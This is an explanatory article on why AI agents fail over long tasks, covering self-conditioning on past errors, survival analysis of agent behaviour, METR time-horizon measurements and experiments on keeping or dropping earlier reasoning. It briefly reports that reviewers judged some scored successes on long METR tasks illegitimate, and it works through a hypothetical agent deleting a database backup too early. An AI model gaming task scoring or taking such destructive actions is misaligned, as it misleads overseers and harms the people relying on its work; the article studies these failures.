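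Their other results don't settle which explanation is right. Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step did self-condition, but they differ from the thinking models in both respects, since they had not had the same training and their earlier reasoning stayed in the context. The researchers had to leave it there because the models otherwise imitated the bare answers in the history and stopped reasoning after a few turns. They also had to write artificial reasoning for the planted answers, and they point out that an artificial mistake can occur in either the lookup or the addition, which makes the test hard to control.

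A better test would keep a thinking model's earlier reasoning in the context. Many commercial services now do this by default, so it would be useful to know whether keeping the reasoning brings back some self-conditioning.

Removing old errors from the context also helped models that don't think. In a test with Gemma3 12B, the fewer recent turns were kept in the context, the longer the model lasted. This is consistent with self-conditioning, but the shorter context could also have helped, because Gemma3 12B is small enough for length to matter. Removing old turns works in this task because the latest total summarises everything before it. It can do harm in tasks where old observations still matter. On CodeGym, for example, deleting them made Qwen3-8B loop more often.

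Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six words' values at once. With thinking, and with accuracy of at least 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add the values of up to 120 words, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the compounding formula, 120 additions require an accuracy of about 99.81% on each, and 2,176 require about 99.99%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step therefore produces an eighteenfold difference in length. All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

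### Signs of self-conditioning in agent benchmarks

The running sum is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs on three agent benchmarks. ALFWorld and WebShop are the simulated household and shop from the ReAct experiments, and GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that often require several tools. Other researchers had already annotated these runs with the reasons for failure, and Sinha and colleagues searched the annotations for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake until the run failed.

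An estimated 48% of the failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA, all rough figures, resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. In an ALFWorld run, an early note about the agent's progress left out which objects it had visited, and all the later notes did too.

These percentages are much weaker evidence than the planted errors. The ALFWorld run fits self-conditioning well, because each note seems to copy a defect in the one before. But an agent may also repeat a bad search because it has no better idea, or because the shop doesn't stock the product, and it would do so even if it couldn't see its earlier searches. Showing that earlier errors caused later ones would require replaying the same run with the earlier ones corrected. The researchers also say it is hard to judge whether a given step in such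 tasks was correct.

### Hazard and survival

An average error rate does not show when in an episode the errors occur. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, was made for questions of this kind. Let T be the step at which some event first happens, such as the agent's first error. The hazard at step t is the probability that it happens then, given that it has not happened yet:

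h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The survival curve S(t) is the probability that it has not happened by the end of step t:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

Suppose 60 out of 1,000 episodes have an error at step 1, and 47 of the remaining 940 have one at step 2. The hazards are 6% and 5%, and survival after two steps is 0.94 × 0.95, or 89.3%. The compounding formula, S(n) = pⁿ, is the special case in which the hazard is 1 − p at every step.

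The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the survival curve by putting the observed share of events at each step into this product. It also handles episodes that stop before the event happens, for instance at a step limit, by counting them among the episodes at risk for as long as they last, without guessing what would have happened next.

### Waiting for a second marshmallow

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) applied these methods to a version of the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offer children one treat now or two later. The agent has one marshmallow, and at each of 20 steps it replies either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating ends the episode, while an agent that waits to the end gets two. The researchers tracked eating early as the event.

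They used eight models, among them GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek 3.1, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The prompt could make the agent a child, an adult or a senior, and could tell it that it craved marshmallows, liked them or was neutral. Some agents saw what other agents were doing. Some had to use a tool for asking themselves questions, while for others this was optional. In all, the researchers collected 84,540 trajectories, and in 14,025 of them, or 16.6%, the agent ate early. (The paper gives the share as 17.6%, which appears to be an average over experimental conditions instead of over trajectories.)

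The risk of eating was highest at the start. About 6% of agents ate at the first step, and the average hazard over the remaining steps was below 1%. These figures, which seem to reverse the running-sum result, average over very different agents. GPT-4o-mini rarely ate at any point, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ate mostly in the first few steps. For Llama 3.1 8B and the coding model Devstral Small, the risk peaked early and rose again over the last six steps.

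Pooling agents can also make the hazard fall when no agent's risk has changed. Suppose half of the agents have a 20% chance of eating at every step and the other half never eat. The pooled hazard is 10% at the first step but only 2.4% at the tenth, because most of the agents in the first half have already eaten and are no longer counted. A falling hazard in a mixed group therefore doesn't show that individual agents become less likely to eat over time.

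To separate the effects of the conditions, Bogdanov and colleagues fitted the model

ln(h / (1 − h)) = αₜ + X · β

where αₜ is a separate baseline for each step, X describes the condition and the model, and β contains the effects. The result for each condition is an odds ratio. Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of eating at any given step by 8.65, which would turn a hazard of 0.5% into one of 4.2%. Playing a senior multiplied them by 5.60. Agents told nothing about liking marshmallows had about a quarter of the odds of those told that they craved them. Seeing other agents made no clear difference. When the researchers removed the personas altogether, nearly every agent waited to the end.

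This makes it doubtful that eating early is a loss of consistency. The rules let the agent eat at any time, and it has not promised to wait. If its prompt describes a child with a craving, the agent is arguably playing its role well when it eats. Survival analysis would be more informative for a clear inconsistency, such as the first action that contradicts the agent's plan.

The study measures one kind of inconsistency directly, by checking whether the last thought before each early claim contained both a statement in favour of waiting and one in favour of eating. The researchers also measured how dense the reasoning was by counting words such as "because", "if" and "but" per 100 words. The share of contradictions rose from 0.43% in the quarter of thoughts with the least dense reasoning to 1.89% in the quarter with the most. Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that elaborate reasoning should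 not count as a sign of reliability.

That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The rank correlation between density and contradiction was only 0.040, where 0 means no relationship, and the third quarter had fewer contradictions than the second. The two measures also overlap. A thought such as "It would be better to wait, but I'll eat it now" counts as a contradiction, and the words "would" and "but" raise its density too. The analysis covers only agents that ate, so it can't show whether dense reasoning makes an agent more likely to eat. Comparing required with optional self-questioning is a better test of that, because the researchers assigned the condition. Requiring self-questioning raised the odds of eating by 10%.

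The contradiction rate rose from 0.8% for claims in the first six steps to 2.8% for those in the last six. Agents that ate late also cited fatigue more often, presumably because people mention fatigue when they write about long waits. The researchers don't interpret this as a sign that anything in the model was depleted.

### Agents that correct their own errors

The third premise of the compounding argument, that an agent never recovers, is the least realistic one for agents that use tools. A coding agent that breaks a function can run the tests, see them fail and repair it. Let e be the error rate per step and c the share of errors that the agent repairs before they do lasting harm. If repairs take no extra steps, the accuracy that matters for the formula is

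p = 1 − e · (1 − c)

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (e = 1%) and repairs 90% of its errors (c = 90%), the probability that a step leaves no unrepaired error is p = 0.999. The chance of having no unrepaired errors then falls to 50% after 693 steps, compared with 69 steps if the agent repairs none. Making one-tenth as many errors, without repairing any, would extend the horizon by the same amount.

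Self-conditioning can lower the success rate only in tasks where the agent can recover from an error. It makes the steps after an error less accurate, including the steps that should repair it. If a single error made a task fail, self-conditioning could not lower the success rate, because the context would contain none of the agent's own errors until the task had already failed. The drop in flawless runs on the running-sum task must therefore have another cause, such as length.

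Sinha and colleagues tried to get models to correct themselves by prompting them at every turn to check their previous total and recalculate it if necessary. With step-by-step reasoning, the Gemma3 models at first became more accurate, but the checks filled the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and they sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. The researchers conclude that a prompt alone may not be enough, because checking is itself a long task in which the model can make mistakes.

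The running-sum task makes self-correction unusually hard, however, because the model never gets feedback that its total is wrong. Agents often do get such feedback from tools, and even the small Qwen3-8B sometimes broke out of its loops on CodeGym without help.

Some errors can't be undone, however good the feedback is, such as ruining an ingredient in Yu and colleagues' cooking game. If an agent can recover from its other errors, the compounding formula is best applied only to the irreversible ones. For a customer-service agent, that would mean counting payments to the wrong customer but not lookups of the wrong order, which can be repeated without lasting harm.

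### How long a task agents can now complete

The experiments above use models at least one generation old, and their horizons of 15 turns or 2,176 additions are weak evidence of what agents can do at the end of 2026. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) starts from the observation that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

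METR measures length by how long a task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the procedure is as follows:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes its length. If there are no reliable times, METR uses an estimate.
2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
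4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish much faster, partly because they take fewer actions. A thousand one-hour problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel, and adding 2,176 numbers is not a long task for the same reason.

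Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results, which include much longer tasks, on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did less well where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains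 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

METR's numbers also allow a rough test of the compounding formula. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR report from May 2026 that put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours and the 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours, a ratio of 8. Across individual models, the ratio was roughly four to ten. A constant rate of fatal errors per hour of human work would give a smaller ratio, ln(0.5) / ln(0.8), or about 3.1. An error rate that rose during the task would make the ratio smaller still.

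Differences between tasks probably explain this. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance of success on every task, six attempts would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of tasks. An agent that fails a long task every time is probably missing something the task requires, rather than slipping at random. METR's ratio can't show whether agents become less accurate during an episode, because the differences between tasks would hide the effect.

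The pace of progress is better established than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in several ways to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

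According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks of more than eight hours were illegitimate.

Agents look much less capable on work inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons that forecasters extrapolated from METR's data for the same models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations are not METR's measurements, and the companies' tasks are different, so the gap does not show that METR measured its tasks wrongly. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, while real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when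 people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

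## Whether earlier reasoning should stay in the context

Suppose the shop's agent works out at step 4 that it should refund $40 to the customer's bank card, or offer store credit if the card has expired. Over the next few steps it looks up the card and the customer's address. If the harness has dropped the thought from step 4 by then, the context still contains the order record and the shop's rules, but not the decision. The agent has to work out the refund again and may get a different answer. But if the thought wrongly gave the amount as $60, keeping it leaves the mistake in the context for every later step, and models tend to make more errors when their context contains their own earlier ones.

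Keeping earlier reasoning in the context helps only if it contains something the agent still needs and can't easily get from the rest of the context, that content is correct, and the model uses it. Most experiments compare an agent that keeps all its thoughts with one that keeps none, so they measure the combined effect of these conditions. The main comparisons keep the record of actions and observations in both cases, because agents often repeat a completed call once its record is gone.

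### Gains from keeping the thoughts

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTool*, trained small models to solve mathematics and science problems by alternating between reasoning and short programs. They compared a version that kept its earlier reasoning in the context with one that kept only the programs' output. Keeping the reasoning raised the score on all seven benchmarks. On AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics competition, the average score over eight attempts rose from 25.8% to 30.0%, a gain of a little more than one problem. The relative gains were 9.0% on AIME 2024 and 3.2% on MATH500, an easier set.

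He and colleagues think that an agent without its earlier thoughts has to rebuild constraints, hypotheses and partial results from the tool outputs, and that errors accumulate as it does so. Training may also explain some of the drop in performance. The model learned from trajectories in which each step followed the earlier thoughts as well as the earlier results. If the researchers removed the thoughts only at test time, they gave the model a kind of history it had not seen in training.

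The same caveat may apply to MiniMax's finding that keeping earlier reasoning in the context helped its M2 models, since those models were also trained on trajectories with thoughts between the actions (*The MiniMax-M2 Series*).

The gain was smaller on BFCL, a widely used benchmark of tool calling. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models scored about 2 to 5% higher on BFCL's multi-turn tasks when the harness kept their thoughts. Changing only the random seed could shift multi-turn scores by up to about 3%, although the researchers averaged this comparison over three seeds. The layout of the history mattered more than whether it included the thoughts. Scores were 6 to 8% higher when the harness passed the history as separate messages in the model's own format than when it put the same content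 into one long message.

### Copying a run and dropping its thoughts

In a more controlled comparison, *Think or Remember*, Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) let an agent begin a task and then continued the run twice from the same point, once with all the earlier thoughts and once with none. In their version of HotpotQA, the agent saw a numbered list of paragraphs without titles, opened the ones it selected and then answered. The other environment was ScienceWorld, the simulated science lab.

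| Model | HotpotQA, thoughts kept (fully correct) | HotpotQA, thoughts dropped | ScienceWorld, thoughts kept (solved) | ScienceWorld, thoughts dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47 of 122 | 30 | 17 of 126 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64 of 165 | 42 | 16 of 103 | 12 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 39 of 88 | 19 | 19 of 119 | 18 |
| Qwen3-32B | not tested | not tested | 7 of 52 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 41 of 195 | 23 | 3 of 88 | 20 |

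On HotpotQA, dropping the thoughts cut the share of fully correct answers by 9 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because when the researchers reran the version with thoughts from the same point, the number of correct answers changed by at most five, while dropping the thoughts reduced it by 17 to 22. A second set of runs with Qwen3-8B, on mostly the same questions, gave 66 correct answers out of 164 with thoughts and 48 without. The comparison leaves out questions that the agent answered within its first two calls, so the loss may be smaller for easy questions.

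On ScienceWorld, the four Qwen models solved about as many tasks with earlier reasoning in the context as without it. But they solved only about one task in seven, which makes a difference hard to detect. For Qwen3-4B, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −9 to +9 points.

On ScienceWorld, gpt-oss-20b showed a strong effect in the other direction, solving 3 tasks with its earlier thoughts kept and 20 without them. This model's official message format leaves out the reasoning of completed earlier turns, so Wisznia and colleagues had to build their own format to keep it. They caution that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the thoughts' content from the effect of the formatting. An unfamiliar format could well confuse a model. But they also used custom histories for this model on HotpotQA, where it did better with its thoughts kept, so the format can't fully explain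 the ScienceWorld result.

### What dropping a thought costs

Developers often drop old thoughts to save computation, but a shorter history can take more work to process. A server usually stores its intermediate results for text it has already processed and reuses them on the next call, but only up to the first place where the text has changed. If the harness removes a thought, the server has to process everything after that thought again.

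Wisznia and colleagues count the cost of a run, leaving aside any extra charge for generating text, as

C = cN + βQ

N is the number of tokens the server processes. Q is the number of pairs consisting of a processed token and a token it attends to. For Qwen3.6-27B, c is about 48.7 billion operations per token and β is about 0.39 million operations per pair.

In the worked example, the server has stored its results for a 16,000-token task description. The agent writes a 2,000-token thought and a 100-token action. On the next call, the agent receives 500 tokens of new input and writes another 100.

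| What the server can reuse | Thought kept: tokens processed | Operations (trillions) | Thought dropped: tokens processed | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its work on input and on the model's own text | 600 | 33.6 | 700 | 38.6 |
| Its work on input only | 2,700 | 149.9 | 700 | 38.6 |

In the first row, if the thought stays in the context, the server processes only the 500 new tokens and the 100 that the agent writes. Those 600 tokens take 29.2 trillion operations, plus 4.3 trillion for attention. Dropping the thought changes the text just before the action, so the server has to process the action's 100 tokens again. In the second row, the server has kept no results for anything the model wrote, so it must process the action again in either case, and also the 2,000-token thought if that is still in the context.

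This difference assumes that the agent writes the same text whether or not it can see the old thought. Without the thought, the agent may write something else, which changes the amount of computation. If it has to produce the 2,000 tokens of reasoning again, that adds more than 97 trillion operations, many times the difference in the first row.

To separate the two in real runs, let k be the text the agent wrote with its thoughts kept and d the text it wrote with them dropped. Then

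C(drop, d) − C(keep, k) = [C(drop, k) − C(keep, k)] + [C(drop, d) − C(drop, k)]

The first bracket is the mechanical part and the second is the behavioural part. The researchers found the mechanical part by calculating the cost of the text k as if the harness had dropped the thoughts. For Qwen3-8B on ScienceWorld, with full reuse, dropping the thoughts raised the cost of the runs by about 75%. The mechanical part was 1.5% of the original cost and the behavioural part was 73.3%. Starting from d instead turns the mechanical part into a saving of 14.0% and raises the behavioural part to 88.8%, so the behavioural part is much larger either way.

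The ScienceWorld success rates therefore understate what the Qwen3-8B agent lost without its old thoughts. It solved nearly as many tasks, but it wrote more to do so. How much this affects the cost depends on how much computation the server reuses from earlier steps. If the server reused none, the same runs would cost only 0.34 times as much with the thoughts dropped as with them kept.

Keeping a thought also has a running cost, because every later token attends to it. With full reuse, keeping it is mechanically cheaper until the server has processed about L* more tokens, where

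L* = (a / r) · (c/β + H + (a + 1) / 2)

Here r is the length of the thought, a the length of the answer or command after it, and H the length of the history before it. For a 2,000-token thought after 20,000 tokens of history, L* is about 500 tokens if a 7-token answer follows the thought and about 290,000 if a 4,000-token command does. With the long command, dropping the thought takes a lot of computation because the server has to process the whole command again.

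Keeping only the last few thoughts can cost more than either keeping them all or dropping each one immediately. Each time the agent writes a new thought, the harness removes an old one, and the server has to reprocess the text after the removed thought. In 132 recorded runs, priced as if the server reused all the earlier processing it could, keeping the latest five thoughts cost about four times as much as keeping them all and shortened the prompts by only 1.6%. The cost of dropping each thought immediately was within 2% of the cost of keeping them all.

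### Old thoughts that mislead

In another ScienceWorld test, Wisznia and colleagues replaced each old thought with text of about the same length from a pool of recorded thoughts. Qwen3-8B then solved 6 of 111 tasks, compared with 14 with its own thoughts and 14 with none. Qwen3-4B solved 7 of 116, compared with 11 and 15 respectively. Irrelevant reasoning was worse than no reasoning for both models, as it had been for Qwen3-8B in the file-archiving task.

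Shortening the thoughts didn't cause the same harm. When the harness kept only the first 40 tokens of each thought, Qwen3-8B solved 20 tasks and Qwen3-4B solved 16. The gains over full thoughts are small enough to be due to chance, but the agents evidently didn't need most of the text. Perhaps agents usually state their next action at the start of a thought.

Two runs with Qwen3.7-Plus, a model that Alibaba hosts, show how both keeping and dropping earlier reasoning can go wrong. When its earlier thoughts stayed in the context, the agent wrote the same 371-token thought word for word at calls 60 and 66 and took the same action each time. It seems to have copied its earlier thought. When earlier thoughts were dropped, the agent wrote a 232-token plan at one call and took 617 tokens to restate it at the next, where it seems to have started over. These are two selected runs of one task, so they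 can't show how common either pattern is.

Dropping thoughts can also make the agent less likely to think at all. In most of these experiments, the harness deleted the text of each old thought but left the markers around it, so the model's context was full of empty thoughts. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's output copied this pattern, and its median thought on ScienceWorld shrank from 380 tokens to one.

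Something similar happened to Qwen3-8B when researchers carried its history over between consecutive ScienceWorld tasks. It skipped reasoning at the start of a new task in 117 of 128 cases when the history contained empty thoughts, and in 84 when it contained full thoughts. It never did so when each task began with a fresh context. Carrying the history over also reduced how many new tasks it solved out of 96, from 30 to 17 with thoughts kept and from 26 to 13 with thoughts dropped. Since the loss was the same either way, the old thoughts can't have been its main cause.

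The empty markers may also account for part of the loss on HotpotQA. The runs without thoughts cost 8% to 30% less there, as one would expect if the agents reasoned less, but the uncertainty is large enough that there may be no difference in cost. A fair test of dropping earlier thoughts would have to ensure that the agent still thinks at each step.

### Removing the most predictable reasoning

A harness can also keep some parts of a thought and drop others. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, drop the parts that another model finds easiest to predict. Before each new call, their entropy-based method treats the latest thought as follows:

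1. Split the thought into blocks wherever there is a blank line.
2. Let a second model, Qwen3.5 9B, read the history and the thought, and record how uncertain it is about each token.
3. Average this uncertainty over each block.
4. Replace the 80% of blocks with the lowest averages, rounded down, with a short placeholder.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the second model gives token v the probability p(v), then

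h = −Σᵥ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 if the model is certain what comes next, 1 if two tokens are equally likely and 2 if four are. The method leaves actions and observations unchanged, and it doesn't restore what it has removed.

The idea is that a predictable block adds little to the rest of the context. After an order record that shows a price of $40 and a rule that grants full refunds, the sentence "I should refund $40" is easy to predict, so the agent could presumably reach it again. Wang and colleagues prove that, given the text before it, a block can't contain more information about what happens later than its own entropy. The proof doesn't fully cover their method. It concerns the total entropy of a block, while the method uses an average per token, and a long block can have a low average and still contain a lot of information. The proof also uses the true probabilities,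 while the method takes them from a different model from the agent's.

In tests of the method with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 260 long tasks, the average reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent used 25.5% fewer input tokens and 14.4% fewer output tokens.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Reward with all thoughts | Reward with the entropy-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
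| Office | 50 | 0.818 | 0.776 |
| Security | 60 | 0.478 | 0.707 |
| Web | 70 | 0.721 | 0.699 |
| All | 260 | 0.699 | 0.718 |

The whole gain comes from the security tasks. On the other 200 tasks, the average reward fell from about 0.765 to 0.721, so the overall figure is a poor guide to how the method would affect a coding or office agent.

It is also doubtful that choosing blocks by entropy produced the gain in security. On a smaller set of 80 tasks, Wang and colleagues compared several ways of deleting reasoning. All of them, even deleting 5% of the tokens at random, raised the security score by 17 to 29 points out of 100. Such a small deletion should hardly matter, so perhaps the agent did unusually badly in the runs with full thoughts. Over all 80 tasks, the average was 62.7 with full thoughts, 71.8 with every thought deleted and 73.8 with the entropy-based method, which is only two points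 better than deleting everything.

Random deletion also had odd effects on the length of the runs. Deleting 10% of the reasoning tokens cut the total input by 61%, but deleting 20% cut it by only 44%. Wang and colleagues call this trajectory amplification, because a small change to the history can alter the next action and everything after it. That surely happens, but the agent also chose its outputs partly at random, so two runs with identical histories would have differed too. Without repeated runs under the same conditions, the two effects are hard to tell apart.

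### Private reasoning in conversation

The agents discussed so far mostly exchanged text with tools. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that pursue a goal by talking to someone, played by a language model. The agent had to reach a social goal, support a person in distress, persuade someone to donate part of $2 to charity, or haggle over the price of a used item. The other side could not see the agent's thoughts.

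They ran Qwen3.8-Flash in three ways. In the first two, the agent conversed in the ordinary way, and the harness either dropped its old thoughts or kept them. In the third, the harness kept the thoughts, but the agent made each remark through a tool call and received the other side's reply as the tool's result.

| Outcome | Conversation, thoughts dropped | Conversation, thoughts kept | Tool calls, thoughts kept |
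|---|---|---|---|
| Social goal (score) | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 |
| Emotional support (0 to 4) | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| Donation ($) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Bargaining margin | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

A bargaining margin of 1 means that the buyer paid its target price, and 0 means that the price was halfway between the two sides' targets or that they made no deal. In ordinary conversation, keeping the thoughts improved the margin but lowered the other three outcomes. The falls in the social score and donations are no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the whole benchmark, but the fall in emotional support clearly is. Keeping the thoughts probably did little to help these conversations except in bargaining, where a buyer may gain from remembering the most it had privately decided to pay.

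Copying doesn't seem to explain the lower scores. Chen and colleagues measured how often the agent's reasoning reused phrases from its earlier reasoning. In passages of equal length, the agent reused fewer phrases when that earlier reasoning stayed in the context than when it was left out. An agent that can't see its earlier reasoning may repeat it in similar words.

The third column had the best average for every outcome. The harness kept the thoughts in the second column too, so the form of the exchange made a large difference. Developers train such models heavily on tool use, where old thoughts commonly stay in the context during a series of calls, and this may teach the models to use them there. However, Chen and colleagues did not run the tool-call version with the thoughts dropped, so they can't tell how much keeping them contributed to its results.

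### Thoughts whose content exists elsewhere

Wang and colleagues propose that an old thought matters as long as it is the agent's only reliable source for a conclusion, plan or constraint. The thought can be removed once the agent has put that content into code, a file or a tool call, or once the environment has confirmed it.

To test this, they restarted an office task from a saved intermediate state and varied which of the old thoughts the agent could see.

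| Old thoughts in the context | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.8717 |
| Only the latest | 0.8717 |
| All except the latest | 0.7598 |
| None | 0.6749 |

One would expect this pattern if the agent had already acted on its earlier thoughts but not yet on the latest one. In another test, clearing the thoughts after the agent had saved the relevant code left the score unchanged at 0.7587, but the agent then wrote two and a half times as much reasoning. The saved code apparently contained enough to finish the task, but the agent still had to work out again what it was doing.

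These tests are small, and their results vary. In a separate set of runs from what appears to be the same office state, deleting every thought gave 0.8146 instead of 0.6749. This difference is larger than the loss from deleting only the latest thought.

A broader comparison covers 265 points in 31 tasks. At 52 of these points, the agent had a conclusion or plan that existed only in its reasoning. It later worked something out again, reasoned further or changed its plan in 67.3% of those cases, compared with 36.2% of the others. When points were compared within the same task, the difference was about 20 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 37). None of these behaviours is necessarily a failure, and an agent that hasn't yet written anything down may be at a harder or earlier stage of its task.

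In an example from *DeepTool*, an agent works out that a pizza weighs 9/5 of a pound and writes a program to check the answer. The program fails because the agent misspelled a command, and the interpreter returns only an error message. But the agent had also written the answer in a comment in the program, so a harness that kept the program could have dropped the thought without losing the number.

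Some results from *Think or Remember* also fit the proposal. Dropping the thoughts should hurt in HotpotQA, because the opened paragraphs stay in the context but the links the agent has drawn between them do not. It should hurt less if the context offers other help. When Qwen3-8B could see the paragraphs' titles, dropping the thoughts lowered its correct answers from 53 to 47 out of 92, a loss of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 13.3 without the titles. The two losses come from different sets of questions, though, because the agent answered many more questions early when it had the titles.

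The most direct test is to have the agent write down what matters before the harness removes its reasoning from the context. Wisznia and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write a visible note of up to 40 words before each action on ScienceWorld. The table combines two sets of runs with the same settings.

| | Without notes (solved, out of 154) | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts kept | 31 | 22 |
| Thoughts dropped | 19 | 25 |

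The notes recovered half of the loss when the thoughts were dropped, but made things worse when the thoughts were kept, perhaps because the agent then had two accounts of the same task to follow. These results fit the proposal, except for the harm in the top row. But the differences amount to a few tasks each. The notes also roughly doubled the typical cost of a run with the thoughts dropped and made it about five times as high with the thoughts kept.

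The proposal explains why dropping a thought might do no harm, but not why it should help, so it doesn't account for gpt-oss-20b's 17 extra solved tasks on ScienceWorld or for the higher scores after Wang and colleagues deleted every thought. It also can't explain the lower score for emotional support, since the agent's private conclusions about the person existed only in its thoughts. Nor does it cover whether a thought is correct. If the shop's agent has wrongly settled on $60 and the figure appears only in an old thought, removing that thought gives the agent another chance to get it right.

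Some of these exceptions may stem from training. A model may do worse when earlier thoughts are removed from its context if its training histories included them, or when they are kept if its training histories did not. This would fit *DeepTool* and gpt-oss-20b's result on ScienceWorld, but not gpt-oss-20b's result on HotpotQA. To separate the effect of familiarity from that of content, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on histories with old thoughts and one on histories without them, and then test each copy with and without old thoughts in its context.

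## Losing the plan or the state of the task

An agent may lose its plan when it can no longer see the earlier thoughts that contained it. It can also depart from a plan that is still in its context, or follow the plan while being wrong about what it has already done. These failures can look much the same in a trajectory.

### One deleted backup, four causes

Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer database to a new server. It has to keep the backup until the transfer succeeds, because if the transfer fails, the company may have no other complete copy. But the agent deletes the backup too early, which could happen in at least four ways.

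| Failure | What happened before the deletion | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| No good plan | The agent planned to delete the backup first, to free disk space, and then start the transfer. | Checking the plan before carrying it out |
| Abandoned plan | The agent planned to transfer, check and then delete. Halfway through the transfer, it started clearing out old files and deleted the backup with them. | A reminder of the plan |
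| Forgotten constraint | The user said at the start to keep the backup until the transfer was complete. The plan never mentioned the backup, and forty steps later the agent needed disk space. | Repeating the constraint, or a harness that blocks the deletion |
| False picture of the state | The transfer stopped with 60% of the records copied. The agent believed it was complete and deleted the backup, as planned. | Counting the records on the new server |

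A plan sets out what to do and in what order, while a constraint applies whatever the agent is doing, so an agent can break a constraint while following its plan. An agent may have a false picture of the task's state because it ignored a tool's report that the transfer had stopped, which is evidence neglect, or because it never received a report. Leaving a plan is not a failure if the agent has learned of a problem with it, such as the new server being too small.

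### Making a task longer on purpose

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give an example of a planning error in which an agent drops a backup before completing a transfer. Their benchmark, HORIZON, tests how agents fail as tasks get longer.

Wang and colleagues measure a task's length by its intrinsic horizon H\*, the smallest number of actions an ideal agent would need to complete it. The number of steps an agent actually takes is a poor measure because it includes repeated failures, such as fifty failed attempts at the same click. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an H\* of 8, counting from the first search to the checkout.

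They lengthen tasks in two ways. Extension in depth inserts steps that even an ideal agent can't skip:

H\*(s) = H\*(base) + Δ(s)

Here s is the level of extension and Δ(s) grows with it. Each level adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, or two or three filtering operations to a database task. Extension in breadth joins s separate tasks into one:

H\*(s) = H\*₁ + H\*₂ + … + H\*ₛ + ε(s)

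The term ε(s) covers the extra actions needed to switch between tasks and check that they haven't interfered with each other. If three tasks need 5, 6 and 8 actions and combining them requires two checks, H\* is 21.

Success is plotted against s instead of H\*. One level of extension adds different numbers of actions in different domains, so tasks with the same s can differ in length.

### Where the agents broke down

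The researchers collected 3,132 trajectories from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, two models from 2025. They define a breaking point as a range of lengths over which success falls sharply, and argue that no single number could apply to all models and domains.
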